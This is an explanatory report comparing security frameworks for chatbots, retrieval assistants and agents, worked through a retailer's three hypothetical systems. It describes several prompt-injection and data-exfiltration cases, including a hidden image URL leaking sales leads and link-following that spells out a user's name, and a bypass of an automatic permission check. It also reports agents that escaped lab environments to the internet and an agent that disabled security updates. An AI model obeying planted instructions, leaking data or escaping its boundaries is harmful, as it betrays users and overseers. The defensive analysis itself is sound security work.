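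Across all threats, Kressel and colleagues name 100 controls that AI may affect. According to their table, 52 of these are in every baseline, 26 more start at the moderate baseline, 7 are only in the high baseline, and 15 are in none. An organisation that has fully implemented the moderate baseline therefore already has 78 of the 100, and much of its work would be extending those controls to prompts, plugins and models. An organisation with only the low baseline lacks both AC-06 and SI-10, which matters if someone later connects a chatbot like A to company records and nobody revisits its grade.

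SAFE-AI covers agents in less detail. It uses the early 2025 version of ATLAS, which had 14 tactics and no technique for poisoning an agent's memory, so its threat table omits the risk that one customer's message could affect how C handles the next. The table does include Excessive Agency, with the controls Least Privilege, Least Functionality and Separation of Duties. In the accompanying text, Kressel and colleagues recommend human approval for all actions. For C, a clerk would have to approve every reply as well as every refund, which would be safe but would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

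### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST's project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It became COSIS on 20 October 2026, when NIST put "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" to comply with an executive order, which is why its newer pages write "SI" where they used to write "AI". (In control codes such as SI-10, the letters are older and stand for system and information integrity.)

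NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's main page, lists five use cases. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline from January, assigns them to four planned volumes and adds a fifth volume for the overview and method. As of the start of December 2026, NIST had not published any of the overlays, even as a draft.

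| Use case | Planned volume | Published by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI, such as credit or CV screening | IR 8605A | Annotated outline |
| Generative AI assistants | IR 8605B | Description only |
| AI developers | IR 8605C | Description only |
| Single agents | IR 8605D | Description only |
| Multi-agent systems | IR 8605D | Description only |

In January, NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but it missed that date. It planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

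The outline shows how the overlays will work. Their developers start from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and map each attack to SP 800-53 controls. They identify the controls that an organisation should already have from the moderate baseline, then tailor controls to the use case. The sample entry for AC-06, the least privilege control, states that the control is in the moderate baseline and applies throughout the system's life. For predictive AI, the entry explains that the organisation should give users, services, models and data pipelines only the access rights they need.

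The outline's summary table lists 11 sample controls. The outline adds discussion to all of them, recommends a value for a setting in one, and changes none of their requirements. If the later volumes follow this pattern, an overlay will mainly explain how to apply existing controls to AI. That would still help an assessor who knows SP 800-53 well but has never examined a language model.

Agents come last in the planned order, although outsiders most want help with them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that when NIST asked for comments on agent security, the most common answer was to add agent-specific overlays to existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who said this. Agents may come last partly because the groundwork is unfinished. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft update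 of its attack taxonomy with a new index of attacks on agents, and it is accepting comments until 18 December.

A retailer would also have trouble placing B. NIST defines agent systems by their ability to make decisions and act with limited human supervision, which fits C and excludes A. The security vendor ObjectSecurity says the generative use case covers retrieval-augmented systems, so B would share an overlay with A. But ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's example of an agent system is an enterprise copilot that can create calendar entries, and B is a similar staff assistant without the calendar tool. Because B has no write access, it belongs with the generative assistants. It would move to the agent overlay if someone gave it that access.

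### The allied agencies' guidance on agents

Organisations deploying agents have a more immediate source in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance published in May from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued the Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

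The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In their example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent and gains the agent's access to contracts and payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Design and configuration risks come from poor decisions during setup, such as checking permissions only once. Behaviour risks include an agent pursuing its goal in unintended ways, such as turning off security updates because its task is to keep a server running.

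Structural risks arise from connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which an error in one component can spread to the rest. The last category, accountability, concerns tracing the cause of a failure afterwards. If several agents contributed to a wrong payment, investigators may be unable to tell which decision caused it.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles System C. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing that component's privileges, and the agent relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can call sensitive account functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. System C's limit of $200 per refund would not stop this attacker from reading accounts. Checking authorisation for every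 request and separating the refund function from everything else would both help.

The agencies' central advice, which is stricter than most of the controls, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether a repetitive process is worth keeping at all. As built, C goes against the central advice because it can access the whole customer database and pay strangers.

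The retailer could still reach something like C in stages. The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, then gradually increasing access and autonomy, while continuously evaluating the system to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back. C might begin by sorting claims and drafting replies for a clerk to send, with access only to the order in question. Later it could send routine replies itself. Whether it should ever pay refunds alone depends on what the retailer counts as "low-risk", a term the agencies leave open to interpretation.

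The agencies are more specific about human approval. They say the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For C, looking up an order is easy to approve in advance. A refund is hard to get back, and an email that discloses another customer's details is impossible to recall. The agencies suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a human as well when they are high. Approval by several agents seems weak for C, since a second agent that reads the same planted email may obey it too.

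Identity is another concern, though chatbots hardly raise it. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, an entry in a trusted registry, and credentials that expire when the job is complete. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Harold Booth and three co-authors, is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation. If C had its own account instead of borrowing a clerk's, the retailer could see which refunds C paid and cut off its access without locking out the clerk. A separate identity would not prevent prompt injection, though, because C would still be using valid credentials when it followed the attacker's instructions.

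The guidance recommends dozens of practices but doesn't rank them by priority, which makes it less useful to a small company. A retailer with one security engineer could start with the practices that remove access, since those keep working when the model fails.

### Which controls A, B and C would get

The table below combines the baselines with SAFE-AI controls. For C, it also draws on the allied agencies' advice. The uses are illustrative, and a reviewer who knew the retailer's systems might choose differently.

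| Control | Starts at baseline | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-05 Denial-of-service Protection | Low | Cap requests per visitor | Cap requests per employee | Cap emails handled per hour |
| AC-14 Permitted Actions Without Identification or Authentication | Low | Let the public chat and do nothing else | Permit nothing | Let a stranger's email open a claim but not release money |
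| CM-07 Least Functionality | Low | No tools to remove | No tools to remove | Replace the general email tool with one that only replies |
| AC-06 Least Privilege | Moderate | No private data to restrict | Retrieve only what the person asking may open | Open one order's record at a time |
| AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement | Moderate | Not needed | Block outside images and links | Block them too, and limit what a reply can contain |
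| AC-05 Separation of Duties | Moderate | Not needed | Not needed | Have a clerk release refunds |
| SI-20 Tainting | None | Not needed | Plant an invented customer record and watch for it outside the company | Same as B |

SAFE-AI also gives a rough idea of how the work grows. It lists seven different controls for the main threats to A in its table, Direct Prompt Injection and Cost Harvesting. Adding Indirect Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure for B brings the total to 23, and adding Excessive Agency and Insecure Plugin Design for C brings it to 28. Most of the increase comes with private data, the same step at which most of OWASP's LLM risks change. The increase for C is small partly because of SAFE-AI's age, and the number of controls is a poor measure of danger. One of the five controls added for C is Separation of Duties, which determines whether money can leave the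 company without a person's agreement.

One of A's seven controls, Access Enforcement, makes little sense for it. Kressel and colleagues list this control as a defense against direct prompt injection and include a question about how the owner approves access to the chat. A is open to everyone, so the retailer can't use approval to keep attackers out.

### Different kinds, or different grades?

None of these documents ranks chatbots, connected systems and agents by risk. Kressel and colleagues classify threats and parts of systems, and they intend the same table for language models and for older machine learning such as spam filters. NIST distinguishes five use cases but assumes moderate impact for all of them, and it has said it will revisit that assumption. The allied agencies consider agents riskier than generative AI in general, but they ask organisations to grade each action an agent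 can take.

Some regulators do want tiers. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework with an illustrative method for assigning AI systems and agents to risk tiers (OCC, 2026).

The SP 800-53 baselines also rank systems, but by the consequences of a security failure rather than by kind. Together with NIST's use cases, they would give each system two labels. The meeting-room agent would get the low baseline with the agent overlay, and the medical-files assistant would get the moderate or high baseline with the generative overlay. This seems fairer than putting the first in tier 3 and the second in tier 2, and it doesn't require a reviewer to make an exception. The drawback is that neither label depends on how much the system does alone. If the retailer made C wait for a clerk's approval before each refund, both labels would stay the same, because C would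 still be an agent and the worst outcome of a security failure would not change.

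## NVIDIA's autonomy levels and the path from untrusted content to sensitive tools

NIST's baselines and use cases leave out how much a system does on its own. *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* (February 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, grades this on four levels. The levels are based on the structure of the program around the model, and range from a single model call to a loop that the model controls. NVIDIA's *Managing the Risk of Autonomous AI Agents During Mid-Workflow Failures* (2026) uses the same levels.

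### Four shapes of program

At level 0, each user request produces one call to one model. At level 1, a request produces several calls in an order the developer fixed in advance, regardless of the user's input or the model's output. At level 2, the model decides at certain fixed points whether to call a tool or which branch to take, but the program never returns to an earlier point. At level 3, the model can call tools, revise its plan and decide when to stop, so the program contains a loop.

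| Level | Shape | NVIDIA's example | Controls NVIDIA suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inference API | One call | A service that runs a single model | Ordinary API security |
| 1, deterministic | Fixed chain | A drug-screening pipeline | Trace the data by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data misses the sensitive tools |
| 2, weakly autonomous | Branches without loops | A company RAG pipeline | List the data flows, isolate or clean the untrusted ones, consider human approval |
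| 3, fully autonomous | Loops | An agent that operates a computer | Trace taint, clean all untrusted data, consider human approval |

Suppose a model in a level 2 help desk program sorts each question into one of three topics, decides whether to search the company's files, and decides whether to have a second model check the answer. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible paths, which a reviewer can draw on one page. A program with ten yes-or-no decisions would have 1,024 paths. Checking them all would be tedious, but the developer knows the number before launch and it doesn't grow afterward.

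Suppose an agent runs in a loop and has four tools, which search documents, query a database, send email and pay refunds. After each call it can choose any of the four again. There are 4 possible sequences of one call, 16 of two, 1,048,576 of ten, and about 1.1 trillion of twenty. Capping the number of calls makes the total finite, but an agent limited to ten still has about 1.4 million possible sequences of one to ten calls. These figures count only the order of the tools, not what the model writes to each one, such as who gets the email or how large the refund is.

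### Taint tracing

A reviewer lists the paths to find out whether untrusted content can reach a sensitive tool. In taint tracing, software marks a run as tainted once untrusted data enters it, and from then on either blocks the sensitive tools or asks a person to authorise them again. NVIDIA treats everything downstream of the untrusted data as untrusted, including the output of every later model and tool.

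Without loops, a reviewer can do much of this on paper. If only the file search step in the help desk program can return an outsider's text, six of the twelve paths are tainted, and the reviewer needs to check only the tools on those six.

NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" in the general case at level 3, yet recommends it there. The advice makes sense if the tracing happens while the agent runs, because software can then note when an outsider's email arrives and hold back the sensitive tools from that point. A reviewer learns very little from tracing a loop before the run. Any tool can follow any other, so the email could influence all of them, and the whole diagram ends up tainted.

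The problem with taint tracing is that taint persists. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a small programming language for agents in which the conversation with the model carries a label covering everything sent to the model so far. One untrusted email therefore makes every later answer in that conversation untrusted. System C starts when an email arrives, so its runs would be tainted from the first step. Taint tracing would then mean asking a clerk about every refund and every email.

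Developers can limit the spread by splitting the work between two models. In the dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly, while a quarantined model reads the text and returns only values. C's quarantined model might return an order number and one of five reasons for a claim. A customer could still give a false reason, but couldn't change the privileged model's plan by writing instructions into the claim.

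This protection can make agents less useful and slower. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL, a leading system of this type, loses half its usefulness on a set of banking tasks when its policy checks are on. With its checks on, their own agent did about as well as CaMeL without them, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. This is a good result, but it covers only one set of tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that existing methods add substantial running time, which makes them less practical for agents that have to respond quickly.

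A developer could instead follow individual pieces of text, so that one email doesn't taint everything. The taint is then easy to lose. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways this happens:

- The model paraphrases the text, so no matching words are left to find.
- The text changes which tool the agent calls, but none of its words appear in the call.
- The agent stores the text in memory and uses it days later, in a session with no record of where it came from.

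The last of these applies to C, which remembers across sessions. Cai and colleagues built a tool, NeuroTaint, that compares meanings instead of words, tests whether the agent would still have acted without the suspect text, and stores the taint together with the memory. They tested it on 400 scenarios of their own, where it scored 0.928 on F1, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system called FIDES. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows the tool finds, and a perfect score is 1. But NeuroTaint works from logs after the run, so it could help the retailer find the email behind a bad refund only after C had paid it.

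### Does a higher level mean more risk?

NVIDIA's central claim is that a higher autonomy level makes a system less predictable but not in itself riskier. The risk comes mostly from the system's tools, especially those that act on a user's authority or change something physical, such as making a purchase, sending an email or moving a robot. If a system has no such tool, NVIDIA considers misinformation the main danger if someone manipulates it, however complex the workflow. NVIDIA contrasts this approach with a scale from the AI company Hugging Face that combines the risk of the tools and the complexity of the program in one grade.

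Two more invented programs at the same retailer can test the claim. The first is a research agent that browses rivals' public websites in a loop and writes a price comparison for the retailer's buyers. It is at level 3, but it has no access to private data or sensitive tools. A hostile website could keep it running needlessly or put a false price in the comparison.

The other is a refund chain that runs every night. Software takes each new customer email, a model extracts the order number and the amount claimed, and the payment system pays anything up to $200. The steps never vary, so the chain is at level 1. Anyone who emails a claim for $200 gets it, even without a hidden instruction. The level 1 chain is clearly more dangerous than the level 3 agent, as we would expect from NVIDIA's claim.

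The chain is also easier to review, because it has only one path from the email to the payment. A developer can add a step that takes the amount from the order record and pays only if the goods have been returned. A reviewer of C would have to check far more ways of reaching the same payment tool. The level is therefore a reasonable guide to how much work a review will take, though the tools are a better guide to how much the retailer could lose.

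One difficulty with the claim is that a system can have a sensitive tool without anyone noticing. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's red team, warns that tools for reading and writing files often open unexpected ways to run code. A reviewer might list such a tool as harmless.

The other is that an agent in a loop can find routes its owner didn't intend. According to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported agents that went beyond their intended boundaries in the summer of 2026. Some found an unexpected way from a laboratory environment to the open internet. Those agents were running with reduced safeguards, so this is weak evidence about a price-comparison agent. Still, a capable agent in a loop can search for a way out, which a fixed chain can't do, so a higher level probably adds some risk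 of its own.

That newer post has a second scale with four security profiles: isolated, connected, production and adversarial. An agent's profile depends on its authority, the possible impact and the likelihood of adversarial behaviour, not on the program's structure. C would fall under production because it changes live records and pays real money. For this profile, NVIDIA requires access limited to the task, independent checks and human approval of high-impact actions.

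### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Tracing paths takes time and some skill. Two rules of thumb from 2025 replace tracing with three questions about a system's capabilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) sets out the first, which is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication.

Willison counts any web request as external communication, even one that only loads an image. A single tool can also provide the whole trifecta. His example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public issues filed by anyone, open private code and publish changes. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

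Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared that October and credits Willison's idea. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state (alters something outside the conversation) or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three and can't restart with an empty conversation should not run autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check.

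The refund chain shows the main difference between the two rules. It sends no messages and can't access the customer database, so the trifecta is incomplete and the chain is unlikely to leak anyone's data. But it has all three of Meta's properties because it reads email from strangers, can access the payment system and moves money. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the change because he thought the trifecta covers only data theft, while prompt injection against agents with tools can do even worse harm.

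Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. Its developer could remove any one of the properties by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from sensitive data, or letting it send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Meta describes this as a one-way switch. If the agent regained the ability to communicate later, text from a hostile web page would still be in its conversation, along with the private data.

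The rule permits an agent to combine untrusted inputs with the ability to change state, and the original diagram labelled this pair "safe". Readers soon objected, because such an agent can do harm without seeing any private data. The label later became "lower risk". One of the rule's creators explained that a sensitive system is any system that matters for the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. This answers most of the objection, but it makes the rule less mechanical because a reviewer has to decide which systems matter.

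Meta also warns that the rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements. The rule is meant to supplement least privilege.

### Grading A, B and C

The table classifies the retailer's systems by NVIDIA's levels and the three properties. The third column combines Willison's category of private data with Meta's category of sensitive systems, and the fifth combines outside communication with changing state.

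| System | NVIDIA level | Private data or sensitive systems | Untrusted content | Communicates or changes state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping chatbot | 0 | No | The shopper's own messages | No | Passes both rules |
| B, staff assistant | 2 | Documents and customer database | Customer email | Displays outside images and links | Fails both |
| C, refund agent | 3 | Same as B, plus payments | Customer email | Sends email, pays refunds | Fails both |
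| Research agent | 3 | No | Public websites | Makes web requests | Passes both |
| Refund chain | 1 | Payments | Customer email | Pays refunds | Fails the Rule of Two only |

B is at level 2 because NVIDIA uses a company RAG pipeline as its example of that level. If B's software always searched the same sources in the same order, B would arguably be at level 1, but it could leak just as much. A reviewer who looked only for tools that buy, send or move things would find none in B and might approve it. NVIDIA's post does mention that data can escape when software displays formatted text, so a careful reader would catch the problem.

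B is read-only, but data can leak through the outside images it displays, which completes the trifecta. Salesforce's Agentforce had this weakness in 2025, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Researchers put instructions in a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, it added an image whose URL contained the email addresses of other sales leads. Salesforce blocked images from untrusted sites, but the researchers had registered an expired domain that was on its approved list.

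Willison thinks the exit path is generally the easiest property to remove, and this is true of B. B would lose very little without outside images and links, and it would then pass both rules, but it would be much less useful to staff without the customer email or the database. A planted email could still make B give an employee a false answer. OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing network requests but doesn't stop injected text from affecting answers.

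Exit paths can be hard to close completely. Anthropic's Claude had a web tool designed not to open addresses the model had made up, which should have stopped it from putting stolen data in an address. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links in order. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links. The retailer should therefore test B again after blocking outside images, and check any other program that displays B's answers.

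C carries memory from one session to the next, which creates another problem under Meta's rule. The rule applies to one session and assumes that each new session starts with a clean conversation. With C, planted text could return in a later session that reads nothing from outsiders. Unless the retailer separates or clears that memory, it should treat all of C's sessions as one.

### If a system needs all three properties

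C can't easily give up any of the three, because its job is to read claims, look up orders and pay refunds. Under Meta's rule, a clerk would therefore have to approve its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some evidence on how well people do this, from a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

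Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the drop over a session is a bad sign for a clerk who approves refunds all day. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. The retailer might therefore get better decisions by asking its clerk to review fewer, larger batches of refunds alongside the original orders.

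Meta also accepts another reliable means of validation in place of a person. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. With it off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of the resistance seems to come from the models themselves. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, despite a similar automatic review.

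Meta intended the Rule of Two to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and these results don't show that they can. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and the testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not the ones they were testing. Attackers who can adapt do much better. Willison summarises a 2025 paper in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

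A few weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked against the automatic check 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the agent had run hostile code without detecting it, rather than followed planted instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failures, but that distinction doesn't protect an owner whose agent runs hostile code. For C, a fixed limit on total refunds is safer than relying on a tired clerk or an automatic check, because it still works when both miss an attack.

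The retailer might also try to satisfy the rule by splitting C into an agent that reads email and an agent that pays refunds. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) shows why this can fail, using a team of agents that handles a small firm's invoices. One agent reads suppliers' email, and others check invoices, approve payments and send the money. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two, but the team breaks it because a planted instruction can pass from the agent that reads email to the ones that handle money.

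Alhindi proposes fixing every connection between agents and tools before the team starts, and having seL4, a small and mathematically verified operating system kernel, enforce them. A reviewer can then check the whole team for dangerous combinations in advance. On a standard set of prompt injection tests, these limits reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. They don't verify that an invoice is genuine, though, so an agent with permission to approve payments can still approve a false one. If the retailer splits C in two, it should grade the pair as a single system, which still has all three properties.

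## AWS's four scopes for agentic systems

In November 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts systems into four scopes and lists security measures for each. Unlike NVIDIA's levels and Meta's rule, the scopes depend partly on who starts the system.

### Agency, autonomy and the scopes

AWS defines agency as the range of actions a system is permitted and able to take, including which other systems it can interact with and what it can change in them. Autonomy is how much the system decides and acts without human intervention, including when it runs and whether someone has to approve its actions. An agent that has many tools but needs approval each time it uses one would have high agency and low autonomy.

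AWS does not fully separate agency from autonomy. Its definition of agency also includes how tightly people constrain the agent, and its example of full agency is an agent that decides for itself how to reach a goal, which sounds more like autonomy. In the matrix, agency and autonomy always rise together, from none to limited, high and full.

AWS explains the scopes with an assistant that arranges meetings:

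- **Scope 1, no agency.** Someone asks when a colleague is free. The assistant reads both calendars and suggests times, and the person books the meeting by hand.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency.** The assistant suggests a time and sends the invitation only after the person approves it.
- **Scope 3, supervised agency.** The person asks for a meeting, and the assistant picks a time and books it without checking back.
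- **Scope 4, full agency.** Nobody asks. Another program's summary of a video call shows that six people agreed to meet on Friday, so the assistant finds a time and books it.

Three questions are usually enough to find a system's scope. If the system can't change anything, it is in Scope 1. If it can make changes but a person approves each one, it is in Scope 2. If it makes changes without approval, it is in Scope 3 when a person starts each run and in Scope 4 when it starts itself.

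AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, from May 2026, strictly separates Scope 2 from Scope 3. A system that can make even one change without a person approving that specific change is in Scope 3 or higher. If the retailer required approval for System C's refunds but let it send email without approval, C would still be above Scope 2.

### What changes in the six security dimensions

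For each scope, AWS lists measures under six headings, which it calls security dimensions. The table gives the main ones.

| Dimension | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | User and service log in; read-only permissions | Verify who approves | Agent has its own login and delegated authority | Verify identity continuously |
| Data, memory and state | File and resource permissions | Access by role; agent mostly reads | Access depends on context; extra rights are brief | Recheck access continuously, based on behaviour |
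| Logging | Local activity and changes | Recommendations and approval decisions | All actions and the reasoning behind them | Behaviour patterns; automatic linking of incidents |
| Agent and model controls | Isolated processes; input and output checks | A gate that enforces approval | Containers and sandboxed tools | Anomaly detection and automatic containment |
| Limits on agency | Fixed | People approve any change to the limits | Limits adjust during a run, with automatic checks | Limits adjust themselves |
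| Orchestration | Fixed path, few connections | Several steps; tools wait for approval | Agent chooses tools and works in parallel | Several agents coordinate and find new services |

The orchestration row mostly describes what systems in each scope do, so it is less useful as a list of protections. The identity row is more practical, and the meeting assistant example shows how its requirements increase across the scopes.

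In Scope 1, both the user and the assistant's service account log in. The service account has read-only access, limited to the systems it needs. The main danger is the confused deputy problem, in which someone uses a program with broad permissions to get what their own account can't. If the assistant can read every calendar, a trainee could ask it about the chief executive's appointments.

In Scope 2, the company also has to know who approved an invitation. AWS suggests multi-factor authentication for approvers, cryptographic signatures on their decisions, and approvals that expire. Without these, an attacker might forge an approval or reuse an old one.

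The Scope 3 assistant acts without checking back with the user, so it needs its own identity and a way to act for the person who started it. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends sending the user's identity with each request as a signed statement and never letting the agent take on the user's credentials. An agent that assumed the user's role would get all of the user's permissions for the session, and the logs would no longer show clearly whether the agent or the user had acted.

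At Scope 4, AWS wants the company to keep verifying the agent's identity while it runs. In the example, the assistant books the meeting under the identity of the person who wanted it. C has no such identity to act under. A customer's email starts it, and the customer has no account on the retailer's systems whose permissions could limit what C does, so the retailer has to set those limits itself.

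Memory also needs more protection in the higher scopes. In its May 2026 post, AWS recommends that agents in Scopes 1 and 2 be able to read their memory but not alter it. It also recommends expiry dates, separate memory for each user or task, and signatures that reveal unauthorised changes. Signatures would do little to protect C, because a planted instruction that C itself saved would look authorised.

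The self-adjusting limits in Scope 4 suit C badly. A cap on total refunds protects the retailer because the contents of an email can't change it. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a later post, suits C better because it recommends starting with fixed rules enforced outside the model. It also recommends that a person make the final decision when an agent initiates a financial transaction. AWS would exempt routine, low-risk actions from review so that reviewers stay attentive.

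### The earlier matrix, based on ownership

AWS's earlier scoping matrix, from *Securing generative AI* (2023), has five scopes, which differ from the four for agentic systems. The five are numbered from least to greatest ownership of the model and its data. Scope 1 is a public chatbot that employees use, and Scope 2 is a business application with AI features built in. In Scope 3, a company builds its own application on another company's model. In Scope 4, the company fine-tunes such a model, training it further on its own data, and in Scope 5 it trains a model from scratch.

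If the retailer built A, B and C on a supplier's model, all three would be in Scope 3. The current version of AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* uses a customer support chatbot with RAG as its example of that scope. If the retailer bought C as a feature of a vendor's software, C would move to Scope 2 but could still pay refunds.

The ownership scopes therefore help a company decide which work falls to it, rather than rank systems by danger. In Scopes 1 and 2, the company mostly checks contracts and the supplier's safeguards, while from Scope 3 upward it has to model the threats to its own application. AWS still uses both matrices and introduces them side by side in its security reference architecture (AWS, 2026). Since "Scope 3" means something different in each, a company's inventory should record which matrix a number comes from.

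The older matrix covers one risk that the newer one leaves out. AWS warns that a model fine-tuned on personal data will contain that data, and that there is no easy way to filter its output by user. If the retailer fine-tuned A on old customer emails, A could reveal private details to any shopper. Its ownership scope would rise from 3 to 4, but its agentic scope would stay at 1 because A still couldn't change anything.

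### Grading A, B and C

A is in Scope 1. B appears to be there too, since staff start every run and B changes nothing. B is much like the assistant that reads calendars, but its data is more sensitive. AWS's scopes have no equivalent of the middle tier for systems that read private data but cannot act.

B doesn't quite fit Scope 1 if its model writes its own searches. AWS also requires Scope 1 systems to follow paths fixed in advance, with branches only where the developer designed them, and it lists autonomous read-only queries under Scope 2. One could therefore argue for moving B up to Scope 2, but that scope is meant for systems that can make changes once someone approves them, and B makes none. The argument also depends on how B searches, which, as with NVIDIA's levels, doesn't affect how much B can leak.

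AWS's advice for Scope 1 is too relaxed for B. The May 2026 post describes the risk as limited because such a system can't take direct action. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* says a customer's existing compute, access and network controls are sufficient. Another AWS paper, *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework* (Medgyessy, 2026), rates the risk as minimal because a compromised interaction affects only that request.

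One request can leak data from B through a displayed image. For Scope 1, AWS recommends comparing the path a workflow takes with the expected path, but this would miss the leak because B would retrieve, answer and display as designed. Checks on B's output could stop the leak if they were set to block outside addresses.

Most of AWS's suitable advice for B accompanies the ownership matrix, where AWS tells companies that build on another company's model to apply detailed access rules and filter data before it reaches the model. For Scope 1 of the agentic matrix, AWS asks for read-only permissions limited to the systems the workflow needs. B could meet that requirement and still let any employee query the whole customer database.

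C is in Scope 4 because a customer's email starts it and nobody approves its refunds. It is a modest example, since it works alone with two sensitive tools. AWS also associates this scope with comprehensive access, coordination among several systems and self-improvement.

If a clerk had to press a button to start C on each email, C would move down to Scope 3 with the same tools. This would help somewhat, because the clerk would control how often C runs and might notice a hundred claims arriving at once. It would not protect against a hidden instruction in an email that looks ordinary to the clerk.

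### Huang's two criticisms

Ken Huang co-chairs the AI Safety working group of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Huang (2025) calls AWS's framework valuable but proposes two corrections.

Huang first objects to the name "no agency" and would call the scope "Read-Only Limited Agency". A read-only agent may still write its own queries, choose which sources to open and decide what to present. It can also expose personal data or let an attacker map what a company holds.

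AWS's definition supports him, because reading a database is an operation a system has permission to perform, so a system that can do it has some agency. His examples fit AWS's Scope 1 less well, because an assistant that follows a fixed path doesn't choose its own sources. Still, the name matters if it leads reviewers to approve systems like B with little scrutiny, and AWS's "minimal" rating suggests it might. A new name alone, though, wouldn't distinguish B from A.

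Huang's second objection is that a single ladder mixes what a system can do to data with how closely people oversee it. His example is a fraud-detection agent that monitors payments around the clock, analyses millions of transactions a day and opens its own investigations. It can't block a payment or change an account, so it only flags suspicious cases for people to review.

The fraud agent doesn't fit well into any of AWS's four scopes. It is read-only, as in Scope 1, but it starts itself and runs continuously, as in Scope 4. An agent that makes changes only with approval clearly belongs in Scope 2, so Huang overstates the case when he claims that AWS would put the two agents in similar categories.

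His solution is a grid. One axis is whether the agent can read, write or do both, and the other is how independently it works. He calls the second axis the agency level, although AWS would call it autonomy. He scores each axis from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. The letters in his scopes are unrelated to the retailer's Systems A, B and C.

| | Low: people approve most or all decisions | Medium: people approve high-risk operations | High: people review afterwards |
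|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 1A, score 1 | 1B, score 2 | 1C, score 3 |
| Write only | 2A, score 2 | 2B, score 4 | 2C, score 6 |
| Read and write | 3A, score 3 | 3B, score 6 | 3C, score 9 |

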